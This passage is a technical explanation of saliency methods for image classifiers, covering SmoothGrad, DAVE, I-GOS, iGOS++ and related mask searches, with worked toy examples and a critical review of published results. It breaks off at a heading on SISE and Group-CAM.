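Plain gradient maps look speckled, and one likely reason is that the gradient fluctuates rapidly between images that are almost identical. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly different copies of the image, so that the fluctuations cancel and what the copies share remains. It works as follows:

1. Choose a class and a noise level σ, usually 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.
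2. Make a noisy copy of the image by adding a separate random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Run the network forward and backward on the copy to get its gradient map $M_c$ for the class.
4. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $n$ maps, and average them pixel by pixel:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

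SmoothGrad can average heatmaps other than plain gradients. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines it for any starting heatmap, so it can also smooth integrated gradients.

### A line with ripples

A function of one number shows what the averaging does. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x).$$

This is a straight line with small ripples, which never take it more than 0.1 from the line and repeat every 0.126. Its slope, $1+5\cos(50x)$, swings between −4 and 6. At $x=0$ it is 6, and at $x=0.063$ it is −4, so two very similar inputs get opposite explanations. With Gaussian noise, the average slope is

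$$\mathbb E[f'(x+\varepsilon)] = 1 + 5e^{-1250\sigma^2}\cos(50x).$$

For σ = 0.1 the exponential is about 0.000004, and the average slope is within 0.00002 of 1 everywhere.

SmoothGrad is certainly a faithful explanation of a function smoother than $f$, whether or not it is also a better explanation of $f$. Averaging the slopes gives the same result as averaging the function and then taking the slope, so SmoothGrad with unlimited samples is the exact gradient of $\tilde f(x)=\mathbb E[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, which in this example is practically the line $x$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also treats SmoothGrad as the gradient of a smoothed function. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a classifier averaged its own outputs over noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad would be its gradient. Most classifiers don't do this, so for them $\tilde f$ is a different function from the one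 that made the prediction.

Whether the averaged slope also explains $f$ depends on the size of the change in $x$. Starting from $x=0$, lowering $x$ by 1 lowers $f$ by 0.974, while the averaged slope implies a drop of 1 and the plain slope implies a drop of 6. Lowering $x$ by 0.001 lowers $f$ by 0.006, as the plain slope implies, while the averaged slope implies a drop of only 0.001. The two slopes are equally good for a change of about 0.038, and the averaged slope explains $f$ better for any larger change.

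The small fluctuations that SmoothGrad removes sometimes matter, though, because they can explain why an invisible change to a photograph flipped its label. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, note that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that smoothing an explanation by substituting a smoother model distorts it, and they call this loss an "explanation gap".

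### When smoothing improves both stability and fidelity

Yeh and colleagues proved two results about smoothed heatmaps. The first is that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed heatmap at an image is at most the average max-sensitivity of the unsmoothed heatmaps at the surrounding images. Moving the image moves all its noisy copies, and the resulting changes in their heatmaps partly cancel. However, because the bound is an average over the neighbourhood, smoothing can make the heatmap less stable at an image where the unsmoothed heatmap is unusually stable.

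The second result concerns infidelity, the squared gap between implied and actual score changes. If $\Phi$ is the original heatmap and $\Phi_k$ the smoothed one, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\ \times\ \text{average of } \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, z) \text{ over noisy copies } z.$$

$C_1$ is small if the actual score drops for the original image and its noisy copies differ by much less than the error in the copies' heatmaps when they are used to predict the original's drop. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if these errors have different signs and cancel. The theorem as stated requires $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, but $C_1$ must actually be below ¼ for the denominator to be positive. If $C_1$ is 0.04, for example, the denominator is 0.6, and smoothing is sure to beat the neighbourhood average if $C_2$ is below 0.6.

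The line with ripples meets this condition only for large changes. If the test always lowers $x$ by 1 and σ is 0.1, both constants are below 0.0001, and the bound guarantees that smoothing reduces infidelity by a factor of more than 10,000. If the test lowers $x$ by 0.001, $C_1$ is close to 1. The plain slope then predicts the drop at each noisy copy almost exactly, and a copy's slope mispredicts the drop at the original only because the two drops differ. The bound no longer guarantees an improvement, and smoothing raises infidelity at most points.

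Yeh and colleagues measured both properties on real networks, using 50 images from each of three datasets. They averaged over 200 noisy copies of each image, changing each pixel value by up to 0.2. The table gives the results for the gradient multiplied by the image, with and without smoothing.

| Images | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
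| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

Smoothing never worsened infidelity or max-sensitivity, but the gains were uneven. On ImageNet, it halved max-sensitivity but barely changed infidelity, so for ordinary photographs the results are mainly evidence that smoothing improves stability with no measurable loss of fidelity. The infidelity test also used large perturbations (whole squares removed from the image), for which the theory favours smoothing.

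Too much smoothing can make an explanation less faithful. When the researchers increased the noise radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Very noisy copies no longer resemble the original image, so their average gradient describes how the network responds to noise.

### Noise level and number of samples

The noise level σ determines the average that SmoothGrad converges to, and the number of samples determines how close it gets. With σ = 0.01 in the example above, the averaged slope would still swing between −3.4 and 5.4 even with infinitely many samples, because the noise is too small to span a ripple. With σ = 0.1, the true average is 1, but the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 3.5. An average of 50 of them is typically off by 0.5, and reducing the error to 0.05 would take 5,000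 samples.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, show a similar limit on a photograph of a dog. With σ at 20% of the pixel range, the heatmap had mostly settled after 50 to 70 samples, but some speckle was still visible at 100. They attribute this to noise that pushes pixel values outside the range a real image can have. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this happened to 12.62% of pixel values, and every photograph was affected.

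To reduce the number of out-of-range values, Zhou and colleagues propose AdaptGrad, which sets each pixel's noise level in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the range. In a simulated case with evenly spread pixel values, the share outside the range falls from 16.0% to 1.4%. However, a pure black or pure white pixel gets no noise at all. It is also unclear how much of the speckle out-of-range values cause, because Zhou and colleagues define their share as noise and do not isolate its effect on the heatmap. Their four evaluation measures include how sparse a heatmap is and how much information it contains, but none compares the heatmap with actual changes in the class score, so the evaluation does not show that cleaner heatmaps have higher fidelity.

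Each sample requires one forward and one backward pass, so 50 samples take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. This is still far less than the thousands of forward passes that RISE needs. Going from 50 samples to 200 adds 150 passes of each kind but only halves the sampling error.

### Changing the statistic, the baseline or the layer

VarGrad makes the same noisy copies and runs the same passes, but takes the variance of the gradients at each pixel where SmoothGrad takes the mean:

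$$\widetilde M_c(x) = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k)^2 - \hat M_c(x)^2.$$

For the line with ripples and σ = 0.1, this is 13.5 − 1 = 12.5. For the plain line $3x$, whose slope is always 3, it is 0. A classifier that just multiplies pixels by weights would therefore get a blank VarGrad map, although its gradient is a perfect explanation. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) concludes more generally that VarGrad reflects how the gradient changes and is independent of the gradient itself. VarGrad is a poor substitute for SmoothGrad, but it can show where a gradient map is unreliable, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* accordingly treats the two as complementary.

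Some users instead square the gradients before averaging them, which prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the resulting heatmaps can contradict each other at different noise levels. For the function $4x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_2)$ at $x_2=0$, the first input scores 16 at any noise level, while the second scores 20 when σ is 0.01 and 12.5 when σ is 0.1. Which input looks more important therefore depends on the noise level. Ordinary SmoothGrad also reverses the order here, with scores of 4 and 4.4 at the lower noise level and 4 and 0 at the higher one. A user could therefore be tempted to try noise levels until the heatmap matches what they expected, as the same paper warns.

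GradientSHAP changes the baseline. Integrated gradients uses a single baseline image, but GradientSHAP draws a new one for each sample from a collection such as the training photographs. It adds noise to the original image, picks a random point on the straight line between the baseline and the noisy image, and computes the gradient there. It then multiplies this gradient by the difference between the two images and averages over the samples. Without the added noise, this is a method called expected gradients, which Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, describe as integrated gradients averaged over baselines $x'$ from a distribution $D$:

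$$\Phi_i(x) = \mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Random baselines help with the black ball that a black baseline makes invisible, because most photographs are not black where the ball is. The user still has to choose the collection the baselines are drawn from, but the result depends less on any single baseline. In the two-dog example, the empty baseline gives each dog ½ and the half-visible one gives each 0, so each dog gets ¼ if the two baselines are equally likely.

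Expected Grad-CAM averages gradients at the layer Grad-CAM uses. Grad-CAM's gradients at the original image can all be zero if the score has levelled off there. Buono and colleagues instead compute the gradients at blends of the image with randomly chosen reference images. They multiply each gradient by a measure of how the image differs from the reference at that layer, and smooth the result with random noise. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM. In the example with two dogs, blends with dog-free images would have nonzero gradients, so the map need not be blank.

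On the VGG16 network and ImageNet photographs, Expected Grad-CAM had an infidelity of 4.99, against 8.12 for Grad-CAM and 5.73 for the best of the other eight methods tested. The researchers designed the method to minimise infidelity, which partly explains the low score. Its max-sensitivity was 0.194, better than Grad-CAM's 0.27 but no better than that of Grad-CAM++ (0.192) or LayerCAM (0.19), two related methods that need less computation. The results for pixel flipping, a measure related to the deletion test, are hard to interpret. The column heading marks lower values as better, but the text describes Expected Grad-CAM's value of 62.39, the highest in the column, as a success, so either the heading or the claim is wrong.

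In the same table, Smooth Grad-CAM++, which averages Grad-CAM++ over noisy copies of the image, had a max-sensitivity of 0.51, far worse than the 0.192 of Grad-CAM++ itself. Sampling noise from averaging too few copies may explain the difference.

### DAVE: leaving out the unstable part of the gradient

Averaging is a slow way to remove fluctuations if the network's structure shows where they come from. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, use this idea for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them. The mixing proportions, known as attention weights, themselves depend on the image. Each layer can be written as $F(X)=L(X)X+B$, where $L(X)$ is a table of multipliers computed from the layer's input $X$, and $B$ is constant. By the product rule, its derivative has two parts:

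$$D_XF = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}.$$

The first part is what the layer did to this input. The second is how the multipliers would change if the input changed slightly. DAVE discards the second part, which Wróbel and colleagues argue can amplify unstable detail.

The line with ripples can be split in the same way, as $x$ times $g(x) = 1+0.1\sin(50x)/x$. At $x=1$ the slope is 5.82, of which $g$ contributes 0.97 and the change in $g$ contributes 4.85. Dropping the second part removes nearly all of the ripple without any sampling, but the remaining 0.97 is the output divided by the input, not the slope. In a transformer, the part that DAVE drops includes the effect a pixel has by redirecting attention, so DAVE misses this effect even when the classifier relies on it.

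DAVE still averages over 50 altered copies, each with a random flip, a rotation of up to 20 degrees, a shift of up to a tenth of the image and random noise. For standard transformers, the strongest noise setting keeps half of each pixel value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. DAVE computes the effective transformation for each copy, undoes the flip, rotation and shift, averages the results and multiplies the average by the image. This takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes through a rewritten version of the network. Because of the final multiplication, a pixel whose input value is zero gets no score, a problem that Smilkov and colleagues raised about such methods.

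The main test used 500 grids of four photographs from different classes and measured how much of the heatmap's positive value fell on the correct photograph. An uninformative heatmap would score 25%. On four transformers, DAVE scored between 51% and 66%, SmoothGrad between 30% and 34%, and the best competing method on each network between 50% and 58%. A second test measured the share of the heatmap inside the object's box. DAVE scored highest on three networks, but on the fourth it scored 78.6% and another method scored 80.8%. DAVE also did best when the researchers deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first and measured how much the class probability fell.

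These results concern localisation and fidelity. For stability, Wróbel and colleagues show example heatmaps that stay consistent when the image rotates by 5 degrees and shifts by a few pixels. DAVE averages over a range that includes such changes, so this consistency is expected. A max-sensitivity score would be a stronger test.

### Training a classifier for stable heatmaps

Changing the classifier can also make its plain gradients stable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that a one-layer network's gradient changes by at most the size of the change in the image times a factor that grows with the network's curvature (how quickly its slope varies). The line with ripples has a curvature of up to 250, so its slope can change by almost 2.5 when $x$ moves by 0.01.

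Adversarial training should reduce curvature. It searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. Yeh and colleagues had already found that the gradient's infidelity on handwritten digits was 0.36 for a network trained this way and 2.42 for an ordinary one, though networks whose scores vary less also tend to have lower infidelity. Bhusal and colleagues add a smoothing block after the first stage of the network. The block blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, remixes the channels and adds the result to the original feature maps.

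They trained three versions of a network (ordinary, adversarial, and adversarial with smoothing) on each of three datasets, which were small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. They compared heatmaps on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly. When they added noise to the images, heatmaps from the adversarially trained networks changed less than those from the ordinary networks, and smoothing reduced the change further. ROAD scores mostly held steady or improved.

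A second kind of stability, relative output stability, got worse. It compares the change in the heatmap with the change in the network's logits, and lower values are better. For plain gradients on ImageNette, it rose from 2.74 to 2.88 with adversarial training and fell to 2.77 with smoothing. In the main results, the smoothed network was still worse than the ordinary one on all three datasets, for both plain and integrated gradients.

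Sixty-five graduate students rated their trust in the classifications, on a scale from 1 to 5, at 2.02 with heatmaps from the ordinary networks and 3.14 with heatmaps from the smoothed ones. Yet the smoothed networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on the study's two datasets. The ratings show that people find clean heatmaps convincing, which is a reason for caution if the classifier behind them makes more mistakes.

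Retraining produces a different classifier, whose heatmaps cannot show why the original made its predictions. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 66.6%, so for at least 29.7% of the test images the original network was right and the retrained one wrong. If the original relied on snow to recognise wolves, the retrained version might have learned to look at the animal, and the fault would then not appear in its heatmaps. Retraining makes sense for someone who still has to choose a classifier and will accept more errors in return for steadier explanations. SmoothGrad and DAVE leave the network's predictions unchanged, so they can be used to audit a system already in service.

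## I-GOS, which uses gradients to search for a mask

I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency) hides parts of an image, runs the classifier on the result, and uses gradients to decide what to hide next. A gradient alone, smoothed or not, only predicts the effect of hiding part of an image, whereas I-GOS measures it. After up to 15 rounds, I-GOS has a mask that hides a small area but lowers the class score a lot, and this mask serves as the heatmap. Users can check the heatmap by hiding the marked area and running the classifier again.

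### The original mask search

The idea comes from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They look for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse. Let $m$ be a mask (1 for visible, 0 for hidden) and $\Phi(x,m)$ the image $x$ with the hidden parts blurred. The search minimises

$$F(m) = f_c(\Phi(x,m)) + \lambda_1\sum_u (1-m_u) + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m_u\|^{\beta}.$$

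The first term is the class score, which is a probability in their experiments. The second is an area penalty, without which the best mask would hide everything. The third is a smoothness penalty on differences between neighbouring cells, which favours compact regions. For example, four hidden cells in a square block share eight edges with visible cells, while four scattered ones share sixteen. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the opposite search, for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is blurred.

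The mask for GoogLeNet is a 28 × 28 grid, enlarged eightfold to cover the image and improved over 300 gradient steps. The search starts by blurring the smallest centred circle that lowers the score by 99%. This start matters in the example with two dogs because the gradient is zero when both dogs are fully visible and becomes nonzero once the circle covers enough of them. Using a centred circle also means assuming that the object is near the middle of the image.

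In one photograph of chocolate sauce, the finished mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi hid each object by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the probability more. They suggest that ImageNet's "chocolate sauce" photographs contain more spoons than jars, which appeared to be true of the ones they looked at.

The search is slow because each step takes a forward and a backward pass and changes the mask only a little. It can also get stuck in a local optimum, where every small change makes the mask worse although a much better one exists, because an ordinary gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current mask. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2020) shows a mask that settled on a person in a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, and another that settled on the grass in a photograph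 of an impala.

### How I-GOS chooses its direction

In most hard search problems, nobody knows where the lowest value lies. Here, Qi and colleagues point out, the class score on its own is close to its lowest when the mask hides the whole image. I-GOS therefore looks along the straight line from the current mask to the fully hidden image and averages the gradients it meets there. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, applied to a mask. The method works as follows:

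1. Start with a mask $M$ of all ones. Its grid may be coarser than the image, in which case the method enlarges it smoothly before applying it.
2. Multiply the mask by 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1. Apply each version to a copy of the image with fresh random noise, and average the 20 gradients of the class score with respect to the mask.
3. Add the gradients of the area and smoothness penalties to get a total direction $G$.
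4. Choose the step size by line search: try a large step against $G$, and shrink it until the objective falls by enough.
5. Clip the mask values to between 0 and 1, and repeat.

With $S=20$ and noise $n_s$, the average in the second step is

$$\nabla^{IG} f_c(M) = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\partial f_c\big(\Phi(x+n_s,\ \tfrac sS M)\big)}{\partial M}.$$

The line search accepts a step of size $\alpha$ if $F(M-\alpha G)-F(M)\le -0.0001\,\alpha\|G\|^2$. If no step passes, the method takes the smallest allowed step anyway.

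The two-dog function shows what the averaging gains. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be how much of each dog the mask keeps, so that $f=\min(1, m_1+m_2)$. At the full mask (1, 1), where the ordinary gradient is zero, I-GOS looks at the masks $(s/20, s/20)$. The score depends on the dogs in the first nine of these, where the two values add up to less than 1, and is flat from the tenth on. Each gradient carries a factor of $s/20$, because changing $M$ changes the scaled mask by only that fraction. The average for each dog is therefore

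$$\frac1{20}\cdot\frac{1+2+\dots+9}{20} = \frac{45}{400}\approx 0.11.$$

With a fixed step size of 1 and no penalties or noise, both mask values go from 1 to 0.89, then 0.72, then just under 0.50. The class score stays at 1 for the first two steps and starts to fall at the third.

A search that uses integrated gradients can still get stuck. If the area penalty for hiding each dog is 0.3, hiding both gives a total of 0.6, which is better than the total of 1 for hiding neither. Just below the full mask, though, the averaged gradient's push towards hiding each dog is less than 0.2, weaker than the area penalty's push of 0.3 against it, so small steps lead back to the full image. Qi and colleagues report that their search also sometimes stops at a local optimum. They could not prove that it converges, since $G$ is no longer the gradient of $F$. They did show that for a quadratic function with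 its minimum at the baseline, the integrated gradient is a rescaled ordinary gradient (0.525 times as long with 20 steps). The averaging changes the direction only for less regular functions.

### The ResNet50 test

Qi and colleagues compared I-GOS with older methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet50 network, using one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card.

| Method | Heatmap grid | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
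|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 224 × 224 | 0.042 | 0.585 | 6.1 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 224 × 224 | 0.047 | 0.496 | 17.0 |
| RISE | 224 × 224 | 0.120 | 0.564 | 61.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 224 × 224 | 0.091 | 0.292 | under 1 |
| I-GOS | 7 × 7 | 0.161 | 0.663 | 5.6 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 7 × 7 | 0.226 | 0.600 | 14.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 × 7 | 0.168 | 0.652 | under 1 |

Scores can be compared only for the same grid, because a coarse grid reveals large chunks of the image at a time, which raises the insertion score. At full resolution, I-GOS scored better than RISE on both tests and took a tenth of the time. I-GOS needed an average of 13 rounds of 20 gradients, or about 260 forward and backward passes, plus the forward passes of the line search. RISE used 8,000 forward passes, and the older mask search could take up to 500 steps.

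I-GOS searches for a mask with a low class score, which partly explains its good deletion score, so the insertion score is more independent evidence. On insertion, I-GOS beat RISE by 0.021. It beat Grad-CAM at 7 × 7 by only 0.011 and took more than five times as long to compute. That extra time is hard to justify for anyone who needs only a coarse map, but Grad-CAM cannot produce a finer one on this network.

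Qi and colleagues also compared the searches directly, by giving I-GOS and the older method the same objective on the VGG19 network with a 28 × 28 mask and recording how low each got it. I-GOS reached a lower total at all three penalty settings (0.22 against 0.33, 0.37 against 0.49, and 0.61 against 0.68). This is better evidence of local optima than the impala photograph, because a mask on the grass could also mean that the classifier relies on grass. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of integrated gradients, because I-GOS also adds noise and a line search, and no experiment removed the integrated gradients alone.

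### Adversarial masks and other failures

A mask can lower the class score without hiding much of the evidence, because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial patterns, small changes to an image that push the network towards a wrong answer. A search for a low score may produce such a pattern. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask with fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that leaves a pole in place and adds sharp artefacts to the sky. To counter this, they used a coarse grid, penalised roughness, blurred the hidden parts instead of painting them a flat colour, and shifted the image randomly by a few pixels at each step.

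I-GOS keeps most of these and replaces the random shifts with noise. Qi and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on VGG19:

| Version of I-GOS | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| No smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| No noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |
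| Fixed step size | 0.039 | 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.540 |

Without the smoothness penalty, the deletion score improved slightly and the insertion score dropped by almost a third at full resolution. One would expect this from an adversarial mask, because covering the marked pixels ruins the prediction, but those pixels alone do not look like the object. Noise mattered mainly at full resolution, where a mask has 50,176 values to adjust, compared with 784 on the coarser grid. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the search with noise marked each whole leg. Without noise, it seems to have lowered the score merely by breaking each leg.

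I-GOS usually works badly when the classifier's probability for the class is below 0.01 or when its prediction is wrong. In one failure, the probability stayed flat in the insertion test until nearly every pixel was restored. XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, a page for users of the software, gives the same warning and connects the problem to the path between the image and the baseline. If the class score starts near its lowest value, it drops little along the path, so the gradients have little change to describe. This is a serious limitation in practice because people often want an explanation when a classifier has made a mistake.

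### iGOS++: hiding and revealing together

A second example with two inputs shows why low deletion scores can come with poor insertion scores even without adversarial patterns. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog only if both the head and the body are visible, so that $f=\min(m_1,m_2)$, and each hidden part adds a penalty of 0.1. Hiding the head alone brings the class score to 0, so the score plus the penalty is 0.1. Hiding the body as well only adds to the penalty, so the best deletion mask marks only one of the two parts. Revealing just that part then gives a class score of 0.

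*iGOS++* (2020), by Khorram, Lawson and Li, adds a reward for a high class score when only the marked region is visible. In simplified form, the objective becomes

$$f_c(\Phi(x,M)) - f_c(\Phi(x,1-M)) + \text{penalties}.$$

Marking only the head now gives 0 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, while marking both parts gives 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so the search selects the whole dog. The actual method optimises one mask for deletion and another for insertion, then combines them. It also adds a new smoothness penalty that is strongest where neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so the mask can change sharply at the edge of an object but not in the middle of a uniform patch.

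*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the Oregon State University group behind both methods, reports that the insertion score rose from 0.66 to 0.73 at 7 × 7 and from 0.59 to 0.72 at both 28 × 28 and 224 × 224. These gains are far larger than I-GOS's gain over Grad-CAM, though the search now also optimises insertion.

The most persuasive result came from using iGOS++ to expose a fault in a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Some heatmaps highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image. Grad-CAM's map was too coarse to show this and highlighted only the general chest area. The researchers then gave the network an image with the characters visible and the chest blurred, and it still classified the image as COVID-19. Removing the characters from the data made the classifiers perform significantly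 better on new images. Because these tests confirmed the fault directly, the evidence does not depend on a deletion or insertion score.

### Starting from a Grad-CAM map

I-GOS starts from the whole image and has to find the object by itself. In 2021, Zhang, Rao and Yang, in *A Novel Visual Interpretability for Deep Neural Networks by Optimizing Activation Maps*, proposed giving it a head start with a method called SIGCAM. They first make a variant of a Grad-CAM map, in which the weight of a feature map $A^k$ is the average of gradient times activation:

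$$w_k^c = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

They scale this map to between 0 and 1, set everything below 0.7 to zero and multiply the rest by 0.15. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the starting mask, which hides at most 15% of any spot. I-GOS then starts its search from this mask, using a weaker blur for the first five rounds.

On 5,000 photographs and the Inception v3 network, I-GOS alone scored 0.088 for deletion and 0.573 for insertion. Starting I-GOS from an ordinary Grad-CAM map left deletion almost unchanged at 0.090 and raised insertion to 0.655, close to Grad-CAM's own 0.660. SIGCAM scored 0.099 for deletion and 0.676 for insertion. The starting point therefore strongly affects the final mask. A good start helps, but an error in the Grad-CAM map could carry over into the mask.

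In a larger test with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and three networks, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. SIGCAM averaged 0.420, Grad-CAM 0.404 and I-GOS 0.350, but on VGG19 Grad-CAM beat SIGCAM by 0.402 to 0.347. Grad-CAM's insertion score on Inception v3 is 0.660 in the smaller experiment and 0.561 in the larger one, an unexplained difference that is too big to come from drawing 5,000 images at random. Some setting must have changed, so the scores from the two experiments should not be mixed. Zhang and colleagues say that SIGCAM converges much faster than I-GOS but give no times.

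### Fixing the area

The masks found by all these searches depend on how strongly area is penalised. A higher $\lambda_1$ gives a smaller mask, and there is no natural way to weigh a drop in class score against a number of pixels. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid choosing a penalty by fixing the area in advance. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the image, they look for the region of that size that gives the highest logit when everything else is blurred. They repeat this for several areas and report the smallest one, $a^*$, that reaches the logit of the full image.

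They enforce the area by sorting the mask values and comparing them with those of a perfect mask. Suppose the image has five cells and $a$ is 40%, so that the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with values 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.8 and 0.2 becomes (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) when sorted, and the penalty is the sum of squared differences, 0.10. Only a mask with exactly two fully visible cells has a penalty of zero, and it doesn't matter which two. The weight on this penalty is so large that its exact value hardly affects the result. Each mask is also made of soft discs, so it is smooth and cannot contain fine detail.

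Fong and colleagues argue that an extremal mask is informative about a family of masks, since no smaller one would keep the score as high. This is true of the best possible mask, but gradient descent may not find it, so the reported $a^*$ is only an upper limit on the smallest sufficient area. They also found that for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the logit never fell as the permitted area grew towards $a^*$. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because it compares only areas smaller than $a^*$. The smallest areas they tried were 5% and 10%, so an image with an $a^*$ of 10% or less passes automatically.

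The numerical comparison of extremal perturbations with other methods measures localisation. In the pointing game, extremal perturbations beat Grad-CAM in one of four combinations of dataset and network (88.0% against 86.6%) and lost in the other three by 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points. Each mask takes 1,600 steps, so the four mask areas used in this test take 6,400 steps per class. The method produces a heatmap whose meaning is easy to state, and it needs about as much computation as RISE.

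### Many images have several sufficient regions

Work on I-GOS revealed photographs in which a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, but removing that patch did not lower the confidence, as with the two dogs. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how common this is in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. They divided each ImageNet validation image into 49 patches and looked for minimal sufficient explanations. Such an explanation is a set of patches that keeps at least 90% of the original probability when the rest of the image is black, but falls below 90% if any patch is removed.

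They found these sets with a beam search, which uses no gradients once it has an initial heatmap to suggest which patches to try. At each step, the search tries adding each of 15 promising patches to each of up to 15 candidate sets, runs the classifier on the results and keeps the best 15. Building sets of ten patches this way takes about 2,000 forward passes. About 80% of images had a sufficient set of ten patches (roughly 20% of the area) or fewer. With the same number of patches, Grad-CAM and I-GOS could explain only about half of the images. So on such a coarse grid, testing combinations directly works better than following gradients.

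The number of distinct explanations per image is less certain because two tables in the paper are inconsistent. For sets with no patch in common, one table shows an average of 1.87 per image, with two as the most common number, while the other shows that 79% of images have exactly one. If the sets may share one patch, 31% of images in the second table have two to five explanations, close to the roughly 30% reported in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*. The true share could be higher because a beam search can miss sets.

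A single mask can therefore be unstable. In the two-dog example, a search for a small sufficient region has equally good solutions in the first dog, the second dog, or half of each. A slight change in brightness or a different random seed could switch the result from one dog to the other. With heatmaps scaled to length 1, that is a change of 1.41, even though the classifier's behavior barely changes. A deletion mask avoids this ambiguity, because the score falls to 0 only when both dogs are hidden. But it is ambiguous for the classifier that needs both head and body, because hiding either one is enough. The objective in iGOS++ has a single best answer in both examples, but that answer is a larger region and doesn't show whether the parts are alternatives or are all necessary. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how much their masks vary between seeds or between similar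 images.

One response is to show several masks. Shitole and colleagues arrange up to three sufficient regions in a diagram, together with the probabilities that remain when individual patches are removed. They asked 60 students to predict which of two partly hidden images would get the higher probability. Students with the diagram answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly, against 5.4 with an I-GOS heatmap and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 5. The comparison favoured the diagram somewhat, because the task used images with multiple explanations and students could click to highlight the matching parts of the diagram. With an earlier version that lacked the highlighting, students answered only 66% correctly. Still, the heatmaps barely helped people predict what the classifier would do. The group's code library, *IGOS pp*, now includes a 2023 extension of iGOS++ that searches for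 diverse masks for object detectors.

### A 2026 mask search

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAMS, a more recent mask search that works on vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. It looks for a small region of the image that preserves a chosen output, which can be a class probability or one of the network's internal representations of the image. SEAMS fills the hidden area with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same image, which makes it harder for leftover colours and textures to preserve the output. At the starting settings, the mixture is three quarters blur and one quarter distorted copy.

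Trędowicz and colleagues report deletion and insertion scores competitive with other methods, and masks that stay stable when the search starts from different random values. This stability is consistent with the finding that many images have several sufficient regions, because a search can reliably arrive at the same one each time. Trędowicz and colleagues also found that different networks often rely on different regions of the same image, even when the masks preserve the outputs about equally well. The method runs for 2,000 steps with four distorted copies per step, which requires at least 2,000 forward and backward passes, or 8,000 if each copy needs its own, compared with about 260 for I-GOS in 2020.

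## SISE and Group-CAM, which use gradients to choose masks

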